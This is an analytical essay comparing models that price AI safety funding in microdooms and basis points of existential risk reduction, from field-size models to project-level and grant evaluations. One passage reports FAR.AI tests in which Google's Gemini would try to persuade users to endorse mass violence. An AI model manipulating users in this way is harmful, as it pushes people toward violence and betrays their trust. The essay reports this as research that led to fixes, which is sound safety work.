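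On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of the number of researchers gives the same benefit, in this case 1.2 percentage points, so going from one researcher to two is assumed to reduce existential risk by as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. A field of 350 people has already removed about 10 of the 20 points, which seems a lot to credit to the field as it was in 2023. If the first 350 people had achieved nothing and all 20 points were spread evenly over the remaining doublings, the next career would be worth about 100 microdooms.

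The second model is linear. Growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 lowers existential risk by 10 percentage points, and each of the 9,650 newcomers contributes an equal share, about 10 microdooms.

The third assumes that the present field of 350 people already removes 10 percentage points of risk, a mean of 286 microdooms per person. It models their contributions with a Pareto distribution, in which a few people account for most of the total. If a tenth of the workers produce 90% of the effect, those 35 people average about 2,600 microdooms each. The median worker removes 31, and a worker at the 90th percentile removes 269, which is still less than the mean.

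A funder who can't tell in advance who will be exceptional should use the mean, because each grant has some chance of going to one of the 35. A funder who knows that an applicant is ordinary should use something closer to the median. Neither figure measures the marginal effect of adding a worker, though, because this model divides up the field's existing effect. In the logarithmic model, with 350 workers, the average effect per worker is nearly six times the marginal effect.

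Turning careers into dollars requires a cost per career. At $1.5 million, which would pay for ten years at $150,000, the results are:

| Model | Microdooms per career | Price of one basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, 350 workers | 49 | $3 million |
| Logarithmic, 1,100 workers | 16 | $9.5 million |
| Straight line | 10 | $14 million |
| Pareto, mean worker | 286 | $0.5 million |
| Pareto, median worker | 31 | $4.8 million |

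All of these costs are far below the $100 million to $1 billion that Zhang thought a funder might pay, mainly because in the models, the field removes 10 or 20 percentage points of risk. It can't remove that much if the total risk is only 5%, the AI researchers' median. If a field of 100,000 people would instead remove half of the risk, then with 1,100 workers and a 5% baseline, a career removes 2 microdooms and a basis point costs $76 million. With the superforecasters' baseline of 0.38%, a career removes 0.15 microdooms and a basis point costs about $1 billion. The models' creator concluded that an extra AI safety professional removes at least one microdoom in every model, but that conclusion depends on the high baseline.

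The prices also rest on the assumption that the funded careers would not have happened without the grants. If another funder would have paid the same person to do the same work, the grant only frees that funder's money for other uses.

### A fixed share of the risk per doubling

The other common version assumes that each doubling of effort removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk. It came from a 2022 discussion of a table showing the expected value of AI safety careers. The table divided the chance that the research community averts disaster by the number of researchers. One commenter objected that this gives everyone an average share, although 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance of 1,000 people. The commenter suggested spreading the effect over doublings of cumulative, quality-adjusted effort, with each doubling reducing risk by, for example, 5% to 10%.

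If each doubling removes a fraction p of the remaining risk r, and the total effort is E, then one more unit of effort removes about

r × k / E, where k = −ln(1 − p) / ln 2.

For p = 5%, k is 0.074. A 1% increase in total effort therefore removes 0.074% of the remaining risk.

In 2026, a first-year university student who was choosing between AI safety and entrepreneurship built a calculator around this model. It uses deliberately sceptical defaults:

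- The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%.
- Each doubling of research removes 5% of the risk.
- The field will do about 15,000 researcher-years of work in total, adjusted for quality.
- The student will graduate in 2029 and work for 3.6 years before human-level AI arrives and the career stops mattering. Beginners produce less, so this counts as 1.7 years of average work.
- There is a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job.

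The discount for beginners comes from a study of Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers produced 15% of the output. The 30% is a judgement call, though the student pointed to a training programme whose applications were growing by 80% a year while the number of people actually doing research grew by 25%. Multiplying everything together gives

0.0075 × 0.074 × (1.7 / 15,000) × 0.30 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁸,

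or about 2 in 100 million for the whole career. The calculator's headline result is that this career does as much good as giving $13.6 million to GiveWell's charities, counting about 90 billion present and future people. At its default of $4,000 per life, that implies a chance nearer 4 in 100 million. A factor of two hardly matters beside the uncertainty in the inputs.

The 0.75% baseline was wrong. The student had attributed it to Samotsvety, but a member of the group replied that its 2022 estimate was 25% and that even the lowest individual forecast was above 0.75%. The student had used an AI model to help find sources and probably hadn't checked the number. The calculator also cited a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, but no such forecast existed, and the real one was from January 2023. In May 2026, the student added a correction saying that other figures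 were likely to be wrong too, and that the post was only useful for showing what a set of sceptical assumptions implies.

The effect is proportional to the baseline, so replacing 0.75% with 25% raises the chance 33-fold, to about 6 in 10 million. If each of the 3.6 years costs $150,000, the cost of reducing risk by one basis point falls from about $2.9 billion to $86 million.

The corrected figure is 0.6 microdooms, compared with 16 from the logarithmic model with 1,100 workers. The logarithmic model's figure is more than 800 times the original one, although both models have nearly the same curve. Three differences explain this larger gap. Doubling the field removes 1.2 percentage points of risk in the logarithmic model and 0.0375 in the other, a factor of 32. The logarithmic model counts a newcomer as one worker in 1,100, while the other counts the student's short, junior career as about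 one part in 8,800 of the field's total effort, a factor of 8. The student's 30% chance of being irreplaceable accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.

The same model works directly with money. Suppose that total spending on AI safety so far is $3 billion, which may not be far from what philanthropists have given. The next basis point then costs:

| Baseline risk | 1% less risk per doubling | 5% per doubling | 10% per doubling |
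|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | $5.4 billion | $1.1 billion | $520 million |
| 5% | $410 million | $81 million | $39 million |
| 25% | $83 million | $16 million | $7.9 million |

These prices rise in proportion to total spending. If the field has spent $6 billion instead, every price in the table doubles.

### Sempere's model of technical research

Sempere needed a price for his benchmark, technical AI safety research. He had in mind programmes like MATS, which pairs promising researchers with experienced mentors. He estimated what the AI safety community has cost and how much risk it has removed:

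- The community has reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%.
- It has 300 to 10,000 people.
- Each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- Their careers have lasted 3 to 7 years on average so far.

If 2,000 people each cost $100,000 a year for five years, the total is $1 billion. If they have removed 0.2 percentage points of risk, or 20 basis points, each basis point cost $50 million. Sempere ran the full ranges of these inputs through a simulation and got costs per basis point from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of $26.7 million.

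The mean price in his simulation is $94 billion per basis point, far above that median, because in a few runs the community achieves almost nothing and each basis point is extremely expensive. Averaging prices is the wrong way to find an expected value. Suppose a basis point is equally likely to cost $1 million or $1 billion. The average price is about $500 million. But a billion dollars would buy either 1,000 basis points or one, an average of about 500, which works out to $2 million each. Sempere also reported an average of 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or about $7.4 million per basis point. A donor who goes by expected value should use this last figure, though it depends heavily on runs in which a small community removed a large amount of risk.

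Sempere's only argument for the 0.01% to 2% range, the most important input to the model, is in a footnote. He reasons that the reduction isn't completely insignificant, so it must be above 0.01%, and that it is definitely below 50%, 20%, 10% and 5%, so 2% is a reasonable upper limit. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that the true reduction was higher, the community smaller, the cost per person higher and the average career much shorter. The higher cost per person would raise the cost of a basis point of risk reduction, and the other three changes would lower it.

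His upper limit of 10,000 people allows for research that helps with AI safety but isn't labelled as AI safety. An organisation-by-organisation estimate from 2022 had found the equivalent of 100 to 800 full-time workers.

Like the Pareto model, this model averages over past work. Sempere argues that MATS is probably at least as cost-effective as the community's average, because it selects strong candidates and seems to attract some of the outliers who do most of the good. He may be right, but diminishing returns are still a problem. He says the benchmark would need replacing if another billionaire funded all the plausible technical research.

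He also counted only the good the community has done. People worried about AI helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thinks the field may have drawn the attention of people who wanted to build powerful AI for their own benefit. He left these possible harms out of the price because technical research seems relatively harmless, and because everyone who would misuse the warning may already have heard it. A price per basis point only makes sense if the community's total effect was positive.

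### The three-billionth dollar

The most detailed top-down estimate is in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022). The paper is mainly about foods that can grow with little sunlight, such as mushrooms and seaweed. It estimates the cost-effectiveness of AI safety to assess whether preparing these foods for use after a nuclear war or a giant volcanic eruption would protect humanity's future more cheaply.

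They first estimated the existential risk from AI at about 5.4%, after allowing for all the safety work they expected to happen anyway. This is a weighted average of two estimates. The first, with two-thirds of the weight, multiplied a 16% total existential risk over the next 100 years by the 26% of it they attributed to AI. The second was a direct estimate of 8%.

Next, they assumed that about 500 researchers would be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrived, and that doubling the total work would avert another 3% of the bad scenarios. Each of the 500 extra researchers would then avert 0.006% of the bad scenarios on average. With logarithmic returns, the first one added would avert 1.4 times that average. They also assumed that each new researcher draws others in, for an eventual total of 2.3 people, and that a career costs $6 million.

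Multiplying the average values gives about 11 microdooms per researcher, or $56 million per basis point. This estimate counts the work of the extra 1.3 people as an effect of the grant but leaves out their salaries, an assumption the paper describes as optimistic. If donors also have to pay those salaries, the cost rises to about $130 million per basis point.

In the full simulation, a dollar reduces existential risk by between 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 1 × 10⁻¹¹, so a reduction of one basis point costs between $10 million and $5 billion. One of the team later gave the median as $2.5 million per microdoom, or $250 million per basis point. The paper describes its estimate as the effect of money "at the $3 billion margin", which matches the cost of 500 careers at $6 million each.

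That margin is now out of date. The same team member wrote in 2026 that the world will clearly spend far more than $3 billion on AI safety, especially if the total includes the salaries and shares of safety staff at AI companies. With logarithmic returns, the six-billionth dollar reduces risk half as much as the three-billionth. At that margin, the median would rise to $500 million per basis point if nothing else in the model changed.

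On these numbers, Denkenberger and colleagues concluded that even the hundred-millionth dollar spent on resilient foods would probably be more cost-effective than spending on AI safety, with 84% confidence in one version of the model and 93% in the other. Their connections to research on such foods gave them some reason to prefer that answer, although two of the four had also published on AI safety.

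The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, asked three experts to assess the paper. David Reinstein (2023) published extracts from their reviews in *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, thought it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods based on this paper alone. He also thought some of its choices had multiplied the uncertainty unnecessarily. His most serious objection was that companies might develop the foods without help from donors. Anca Hanea, who studies how to elicit and combine expert judgements, asked how the team had decided that the structure of its models was sound, since it seemed to have tested only different inputs. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, called the comparison an important contribution but wanted more discussion of what the research itself might clear up.

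Hanea's question is the most damaging for the AI estimate. The estimate's structure came from earlier work by researchers at Oxford, some of it unpublished, and the team used it because they knew of no other credible public model. The simulation shows how the answer changes if a doubling averts 0.1% or 10% of the bad scenarios, but it can't show what happens if returns aren't logarithmic or if the work does harm.

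Impact List, a website launched in 2026 that ranks wealthy donors by the lives their gifts save, uses a figure of $1.2 million per microdoom for AI safety. That is $120 million per basis point, about half the median from the resilient foods paper, and the team member who supplied that median called this pretty good agreement. The agreement is less reassuring because the two estimates may not be independent. Impact List's creator gets its estimates mostly by having AI models synthesise existing research, with some review by hand, and there is very little research on this question. The creator also says that users can't see the prompts behind the figures, and that winning their trust is the site's biggest obstacle.

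### The number nobody has measured

Both the logarithmic model and the model of a fixed share per doubling need a value for what doubling the field would do. In basis points, the values are:

| Model | Risk removed by doubling the field | How its creators chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic microdoom model | 120 | Spread an assumed 20 percentage points over every doubling up to 100,000 people |
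| Career calculator, original baseline | 4 | Took 5% per doubling from an online comment |
| Career calculator, 25% baseline | 125 | The same 5%, with the corrected risk |
| Resilient foods paper | 16 | Judged that doubling the work averts 3% of bad scenarios |

The student who built the career calculator acknowledged that whether the entire field lowers the risk by 0.03 or 3 percentage points depends almost entirely on the assumed effect of a doubling, which the student had found no way to determine. Jones also had to assume how well safety spending works, and his figure of more than $1 trillion per basis point is thousands of times higher than any of the medians here.

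The shape of the curve is also a convention. Logarithmic returns are a reasonable default if people do the best projects first. But AI safety is a young field without an agreed method, and a commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* doubted that its first researchers would find easy problems to solve. The same commenter thought it unclear whether past work, apart from building the field, had done more good than harm. Returns might even increase for a while, since a large organisation built around a brilliant researcher might make AI safe even if that researcher would have no chance alone.

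Sempere suggests comparing applicants whom a training programme only just accepted with those it only just rejected, to measure how much the training changed their later work. With enough applicants, this comparison could replace guesses like the calculator's 30% chance of being irreplaceable. It would show how many researchers a grant adds, but not how much risk each one removes.

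## Estimates built from one project's chance of success

A funder considering a single grant can estimate that project's own effect without guessing what the whole field achieves. This bottom-up method starts with the chance that the project changes the risk at all. It then allows for backfire, in which spending meant to lower the risk raises it. The expected reduction in risk is

p × [q × g − (1 − q) × b]

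where

- p is the chance that the project has any effect on the risk,
- q is the chance that the effect is good, if there is one,
- g is how much the project lowers the risk if the effect is good, and
- b is how much it raises the risk if it backfires.

Suppose a hypothetical $100 million project has a 20% chance of affecting existential risk. If it does, there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk by 2 basis points and a 30% chance that it raises it by 1. The expected reduction is then 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1 basis points, which the 20% chance of having any effect reduces to 0.22. That is 2.2 basis points per billion dollars, or about $455 million per basis point. Leaving out the chance that the project raises the risk would lower the estimate to about $357 million.

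The chance of backfire has to be large to change the price much. Suppose a backfire would do as much harm as a success would do good. If the chance that the project's effect is good falls from 100% to 90%, the price of a basis point of risk reduction rises by a quarter. At 55% the price is ten times as high, and at 50% the project has no expected benefit.

An "effect" here means a change in the probability of catastrophe. A project can lower that probability without changing the outcome, either because the catastrophe would have been avoided without the project or because it happens anyway.

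### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

Rethink Priorities (2023) used this method for the existential risk projects in its cross-cause model. Users enter a range for each input, and the software draws 150,000 random combinations from those ranges. For each combination, it also randomly selects whether the project works, fails or backfires. Users can then see how often the money achieves nothing, which a single average would hide. By default, the model assumes that a project affects the risk for only a few decades, and it counts lives over the next thousand years.

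The model's default large AI project costs at least $8 billion. It has a 2.7% chance of having any effect and, if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. A bad effect raises the risk by 30% as much as a good one would lower it. A critic rounded the 2.7% up to a "3% chance of success", put the resulting fall in risk at about 0.6%, and arrived at a cost of $133 million to $333 million per basis point of risk reduction.

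That price is probably too low. The chance of success is really 1.9% (70% of 2.7%), and the critic's calculation left out the chance that the project backfires. A successful project would have to lower the risk by about 32 percentage points for a 1.9% chance of success to give an average reduction of 60 basis points. Rethink Priorities wrote in the model's documentation that no single project seemed likely to remove a significant part of any threat, even with a budget of billions.

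The model's output also suggests a higher price. When one user ran the large project with a budget of $8 billion to $28 billion, it changed nothing in more than 99.6% of simulations, so it can't have lowered the risk by more than 40 basis points. In the same run, the project produced an estimated 154 years of healthy life per $1,000. On an $18 billion budget, that is about 2.8 billion years, or 3.5 basis points of the years lived in a thousand-year future with 8 billion people. Dividing $18 billion by these two figures suggests a price between $450 million and $5 billion per basis point.

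The default small project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good. It lowers the risk by 1 to 55 microdooms. A funder willing to pay $300 million per basis point should therefore pay between $3 million and $165 million for it.

The documentation gives no default numbers for either project, though it confirms that the defaults include a "nontrivial" chance that AI work raises the risk. Another user noticed that, by default, the large project is less likely to have an effect than the small one. The team agreed that this looked wrong and expected to revise it, but they defended the low chance of success. They argued that the technical problem may be too hard for any amount of money to solve, or so easy that the money isn't needed, and that even a good solution would face daunting political obstacles to adoption.

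The team had hoped to supply authoritative defaults but couldn't agree on them, and it told users to put "very little trust" in the defaults it provided. The $133 million to $333 million price is therefore one reader's calculation from placeholder numbers, and it shouldn't count as an independent estimate of what AI safety work costs.

The model's more reliable lesson is that such calculations are unstable. When users included the distant future, the expected value of existential risk work swung between positive and negative from one run to the next, even with 150,000 simulations, and stabilized only with billions. The model also draws each input independently, but Rethink Priorities pointed out that if backfires were more likely in the worlds where humanity would spread fastest through space, the work's expected value could be massively negative.

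### Duffy's twelve projects

Laura Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, used the same method in 2023 to test whether existential risk work beats other causes even when the distant future is ignored. She counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until our grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren have died. She invented twelve projects costing $100 million each and varied four inputs: the chance of any effect, the chance that an effect is good, the size of a success, and the size of a backfire compared with a success.

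For the projects with a 20% chance of having an effect, a backfire is 10% to 100% as large as a success. For the others, it is at most 60% as large.

| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Reduction if good (bp per $1 billion) | Expected reduction (bp per $1 billion) | Healthy years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 1–10 | 0.3 | 47 |
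| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1–10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 1–10 | 3.2 | 374 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 5–15 | 3.5 | 422 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50–150 | 72 | 8,525 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 500–1,000 | 55 | 6,320 |

Duffy scored each project by how many favourable assumptions it needed. She considered projects 1 and 2 extremely plausible, 3 to 5 plausible, and 6 to 9 possible but not conservative. She called 10 to 12 implausible because they combine huge reductions in risk with high chances of success, or assume reductions far beyond what researchers in the field claim.

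Several of the top-down models produce estimates in the range Duffy considers implausible. In the logarithmic microdoom model with 1,100 workers, reducing existential risk by one basis point costs $9.5 million, which is equivalent to 105 basis points per billion dollars. Either Duffy's limits are too strict or that model greatly overestimates how much the field reduces risk.

To compare her projects with malaria nets, Duffy calculated how many years of life a one-basis-point reduction in extinction risk saves. If 8 billion people are alive at any time for the next 150 years, extinction now would eliminate 1.2 trillion years of life. Reducing the risk by one basis point saves 120 million of those years in expectation, so at $1 billion per basis point, $1,000 saves about 120 years. She estimated that the same $1,000 provides 19.1 healthy years through the Against Malaria Foundation. Existential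 risk work therefore matches nets if it reduces risk by about 0.16 basis points per billion dollars, compared with 0.24 when only present lives count. At about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, it does ten times as much good as nets.

Duffy considered two causes competitive if they were within a factor of ten of each other, because the estimates are so rough. By that standard, projects 1 to 3 are competitive with nets, though project 1 does slightly less good. Projects 4 and 5 are about ten times as good as nets, and the best project she didn't consider implausible is about 44 times as good.

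The comparison with animal welfare depends heavily on how much an animal's suffering counts. Duffy gave hens about a 90% chance of being able to feel pleasure and pain, and shrimp about 40%. With moral weights close to Rethink Priorities' own estimates, campaigns to free hens from cages do as much good per $1,000 as 1,132 years of healthy human life. The figure for a hypothetical project to reduce harmful ammonia levels on shrimp farms is 1,471 years. Both do more good per dollar than projects 1 to 9.

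With much lower weights, the cage-free campaigns fall to 73 and the ammonia project falls to 18.5, which is about the same as nets. Seven of the nine projects then beat the cage-free campaigns, but only projects 7 and 9 beat them by a factor of ten.

### Funders who dislike failure or harm

All of these comparisons assume that funders consider only expected value, which favours a gamble on saving 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain when the chance of success is above 1%. In an informal Twitter poll, about a third of the risk-averse respondents would take that gamble only if the chance were above 5%. Duffy said in the discussion of Rethink Priorities' model that she took this as a reasonable guide to moderate risk aversion.

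She tested three kinds of risk aversion. Some funders want their own money to make a tangible difference, so they count it against a project if it achieves nothing and even more if it does harm. Even slight aversion of this kind makes seven of the twelve projects, those with a 45% chance of backfiring, worse than doing nothing. The other five, which have a 90% chance that any effect is good, remain worthwhile at low levels of aversion, but most are no longer ten times as good as nets.

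This is a demanding standard, because a project that lowers the risk by one basis point has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A funder may instead credit a project for lowering the probability, whether or not a catastrophe would have happened, and be averse only to uncertainty about whether the project lowers it. On this view, projects 4, 6 and 7 keep most of their value, and projects 3, 5 and 8 lose some value but stay positive. Projects 1, 2 and 9, which have a low chance of any effect and a high chance of backfire, usually have negative value if the aversion is strong.

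A funder who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes should value existential risk work more, since extinction is one of them. Duffy found this increase too small to change her overall conclusions, and cage-free campaigns still compared well with most of the plausible projects.

Her study can't show that existential risk work is better than doing nothing, because she assumed that every project has a positive expected value. She also assumed that backfires are no larger than successes, and she acknowledged that she gave projects a fairly high chance of having an effect. However, she also assumed that bed nets and animal campaigns carry little risk of harm, which favors them in the comparison.

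Rethink Priorities has since applied similar methods to real funds. In May 2026 it launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among existing funds using fourteen sets of moral and empirical views. Some of those views penalise risk. *Data Viewer*, Rethink Priorities' user guide to the fund's numbers, describes one rule that counts every harm five times. If a project has a 55% chance of a good effect and its backfires are 40% as large as its successes, this rule changes its expected value from positive to negative. A project with a 90% chance of a good effect and backfires 30% as large as its successes loses only about 14% of its expected value.

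Another rule discounts the best outcomes. It counts outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile in full, gives those at the 99th percentile 1% of their normal weight, and ignores those beyond the 99.9th. The default large AI project from 2023 has a 1.9% chance of success. If all its successes were equally large, it would keep only about 3% of its value under this rule.

The new model still depends on a guess about how much a successful project would reduce extinction risk, which Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* lists among its uncertain assumptions. The *Methodology* also treats extra money as less effective, without distinguishing projects that become less likely to succeed from those that become more likely to backfire.

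### The objection that safety work has raised the risk

Some critics think the chance of backfire is much higher than these defaults suggest. One commenter on the 2026 career calculator argued that much past safety research did harm because it made AI easier to sell, which sped up development. The commenter also suspected that research on controlling today's models draws people away from the harder problem of controlling much more capable ones. The calculator could not represent either possibility. Other critics worry that safety work creates a false sense of security, or slows careful developers more than reckless ones.

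*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes several ways in which better alignment, meaning AI systems that do more of what their developers or users want, could make the world less safe. One is the "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for a company to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and the company doesn't release it because of the risk to its own business. If researchers then reduce the chance to 2% and the company releases the system, the risk to the public rises from zero to 2%. Better alignment can also make a system more useful to people who want to misuse it, because it follows their instructions more faithfully.

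In Rethink Priorities' default project, backfire reduces the expected benefit by only 13%. The project assumes backfires are 30% as large as successes, so under the formula it would do more harm than good only if the chance that an effect is good fell below 23%. But the critics needn't accept that backfires are so small. If speeding up AI development does three times as much harm as a successful project does good, the chance of a good effect has to be above 75% for the project to do more good than harm.

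One reply is that a donor can choose work that is less likely to backfire. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* argues that several kinds of work could each improve the odds, even if the others go badly. These include safety standards with monitoring, and information security, which could make powerful models harder to steal. It also recommends AI companies that are successful and careful, while acknowledging that many people concerned about existential risk assume such companies do more harm than good.

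This reply answers the objection for some grants, such as one to protect AI models from theft, which has a much weaker link to faster development. It doesn't answer the objection to an estimate for the whole field, such as Sempere's, that leaves out any harm from the AI companies that people worried about AI helped found. The remedies in *Safeguarding the Safeguards*, such as having public interest institutions focus on alignment work that reduces large-scale risks, follow similar reasoning. Nobody has measured the chance of backfire for any of this work, so Duffy's choice between 10% and 45% is a matter of judgement.

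### What evaluators of real grants measure instead

Sempere's review of ways to set a funding bar gives one reason why evaluators rarely estimate risk directly. Sempere thought a project's direct effect on existential risk could be estimated with effort, but gave only a "maybe" on whether to recommend doing so. He gave a clear "yes" to estimating intermediate outputs, such as research or trained researchers. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) had already done this, rating a prize competition, a conference social and a workshop by the "quality-adjusted research years" they produced.

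Forecasts of what a grant will achieve are a newer version of this approach. FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, examined 18 AI safety proposals open for funding on 31 July 2026. For each, its AI forecaster estimated the chance that an outside person or organisation would take some costly public action based on the project's work by the end of 2028. It made separate estimates for a donor giving none, part or all of the amount requested.

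Comparing a project's chance of success with and without a grant matters because donors tend to choose projects that were likely to succeed anyway. If a journalism centre has an 81% chance of success with a donor's money and a 78% chance without it, partly because other donors may step in, the grant adds only three percentage points.

Full funding raised the chances of success by 3 to 31 percentage points. The last column below, which FutureSearch didn't calculate, gives the number of microdooms the outcome would have to remove for the grant to cost $300 million per basis point, assuming the project has no other benefits.

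| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Full request | Chance without and with the grant | Microdooms the outcome must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its campaign statements | $1 million | 39%, 70% | 1.1 |
| Transluce | Two leading AI companies or safety institutes document its tools in official evaluations | $1.96 million | 21%, 31% | 6.5 |
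| Forethought | Two official policy documents cite its new research as a basis for action | $2.9 million | 12%, 21% | 10.7 |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46%, 49% | 6.5 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of the camp's outputs | $50,000 | 16%, 26% | 0.2 |
| Tarbell Center | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78%, 81% | 1.9 |

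Nobody knows whether 250 parliamentary signatures reduce existential risk by one in a million. They could lead to a treaty that prevents a catastrophe, or the signatories could soon forget the statement. Without an estimate of the signatures' effect on risk, FutureSearch's forecasts can't show whether ControlAI is a better use of money than AI Safety Camp. FutureSearch acknowledges that uptake isn't the same as impact and that the order of its results isn't a ranking by merit. The employee who published the results also disclosed the company's interest in promoting the tool.

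Some grant reports describe results more closely tied to existential risk. Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to a team at the research organisation FAR.AI, whose earlier tests had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. After the team told Google, the company built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This changed the behaviour of a widely used AI system, but it happened before the grant, and converting it into basis points of risk reduction would require knowing how much such manipulation contributes to existential risk.

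The gap is wider for work meant to influence the public. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed measuring AI safety videos in quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. They multiply the minutes people watch by three scores:

- **Audience.** A typical member of the public scores 1, and a more influential viewer scores higher.
- **Fidelity.** This measures how well a video conveys its message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber.
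- **Message.** This runs from 1, for exactly what the donor wants people to hear, to −1, for the opposite.

They found good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the global average wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and YouTube advertising about 8.

The results were sensitive to errors. One creator replied that the estimate had his costs three times too high and his viewing figures wrong by a factor of ten. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 to 389. He also disputed the quality scores, which rated his YouTube videos far below Miles's even though one of his most popular was an interview with Miles. *Rethinking the Impact of AI Safety Videos* made the more basic objection that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. Even a perfect count of the people who acted would not show how their actions affected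 the risk.

In *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*, Dickens argues that research reduces risk only if those with power, including governments, act on it. A full estimate would have to trace four steps: the work each grant pays for, who uses that work, what AI companies and governments do differently as a result, and how that changes the chance of catastrophe. FutureSearch's forecasts reach the second step, and the FAR.AI example reaches the third. For the last step, *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter, notes that some of the dangers may appear only in the future, so nobody can study them yet, which is a problem other charities don't face.

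### Why there is no AI safety equivalent of GiveWell

Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for public estimates of what individual charities achieve. To show the format he wanted, he made up an example in which giving $10 million to one organisation would reduce the risk of extinction from AI by 0.01% to 0.1%. If those are percentage points, these small-looking figures imply a reduction of 100 to 1,000 basis points per billion dollars, which is as optimistic as the projects Duffy called implausible.

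Michael Dickens replied that nobody could produce such a result with anything like GiveWell's rigour. Any estimate would need invented inputs that readers would disagree about, and changing them would radically change the answer. He still thought people should put more of their beliefs into numbers. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, added that the field changes too quickly. One study that GiveWell relies on took about eight years from start to publication, while an AI research method can go out of fashion in a few years and an election can ruin a policy group's prospects. She also thought there were fewer small and mid-sized donors who would act on the results.

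Besides the shortage of skilled evaluators, Austin Chen of Manifund suggested social reasons. Publishing criticism is uncomfortable in a field where everyone knows one another. Large funders can attract money without publishing their reasoning, and publishing it exposes them to criticism. An adviser at Longview Philanthropy said it uses cost-effectiveness estimates when advising people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. Smaller donors mostly have to trust the people making the grants. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to the public, cites solid grantmaking processes as a reason for recommending Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund.

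In April 2026, someone asked whether Manifund had published the rough estimates it had been planning. Chen pointed to the YouTube analysis and said nothing else was planned.

The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda thought a full equivalent of GiveWell for AI safety was doomed, but saw some promise in stating assumptions about the world and then calculating what another million dollars would do. Donors could use different estimates depending on whether they expect human-level AI within three years or in thirty. Someone would still have to estimate how the money would affect risk in each case.

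## Why the estimates differ and how much weight they can bear

Converted to the same unit, the published figures range from less than 0.001 to about 1,900 basis points of existential risk reduction per billion dollars. They don't all measure the same thing. Some are guesses at how much risk a billion dollars removes, while others are funding bars, which show only what someone would be willing to pay for a given reduction.

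Estimates for other risks give a sense of scale. Vasco Grilo's *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* (2022) put that fund at 0.64 basis points of risk reduction per billion dollars. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* very roughly estimated that cutting the probability of extinction by one basis point costs between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. The search for large asteroids achieved about 0.1 basis points per billion dollars, if $100 million removed a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century. That assumption is generous, since finding no asteroid on a collision course doesn't prevent anything. A model of reforming powerful institutions, such as the US president's office, gave 100 basis points per billion. Grilo also estimated 3.95 for the effective altruism community's spending on catastrophic risks, including AI, and warned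 that the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

| Figure | Kind | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Effect, not specific to AI | 0.0003 to 0.9 |
| Cotra's pathogen research | Bar, not AI | 0.05 |
| Asteroid search | Effect, not AI | 0.1 |
| Rethink Priorities' large project | Effect | 0.2 to 2.2 (one reader's version: 3 to 7.5) |
| Duffy's projects 1 to 9 | Effect, hypothetical | 0.2 to 7.2 |
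| Sempere's ceiling | Bar | 0.3 |
| Career calculator | Effect | 0.35 as published, 12 with the corrected baseline |
| Climate Change Fund | Effect, not AI | 0.64 |
| Zhang's range | Bar | 1 to 10 |
| Other bars offered in reply to Zhang | Bar | 1 to 40 |
| 80,000 Hours' old guess | Effect | 3.3 or 33 |
| Grilo, catastrophic risk spending | Effect, partly AI | 3.95 |
| Resilient foods paper, on AI safety | Effect | 4 (range 0.2 to 100) |
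| Impact List | Effect | 8 |
| Working back from Todd's claim | Assumed effect | 2.9 to 29 |
| Sempere's technical research | Effect | 37 (median) or 136 (mean) |
| Straight-line microdoom model | Effect | 70 |
| Institutional reform | Effect, not specific to AI | 100 |
| Logarithmic microdoom model, 1,100 workers | Effect | 105 |
| Sempere's floor | Bar | 185 |
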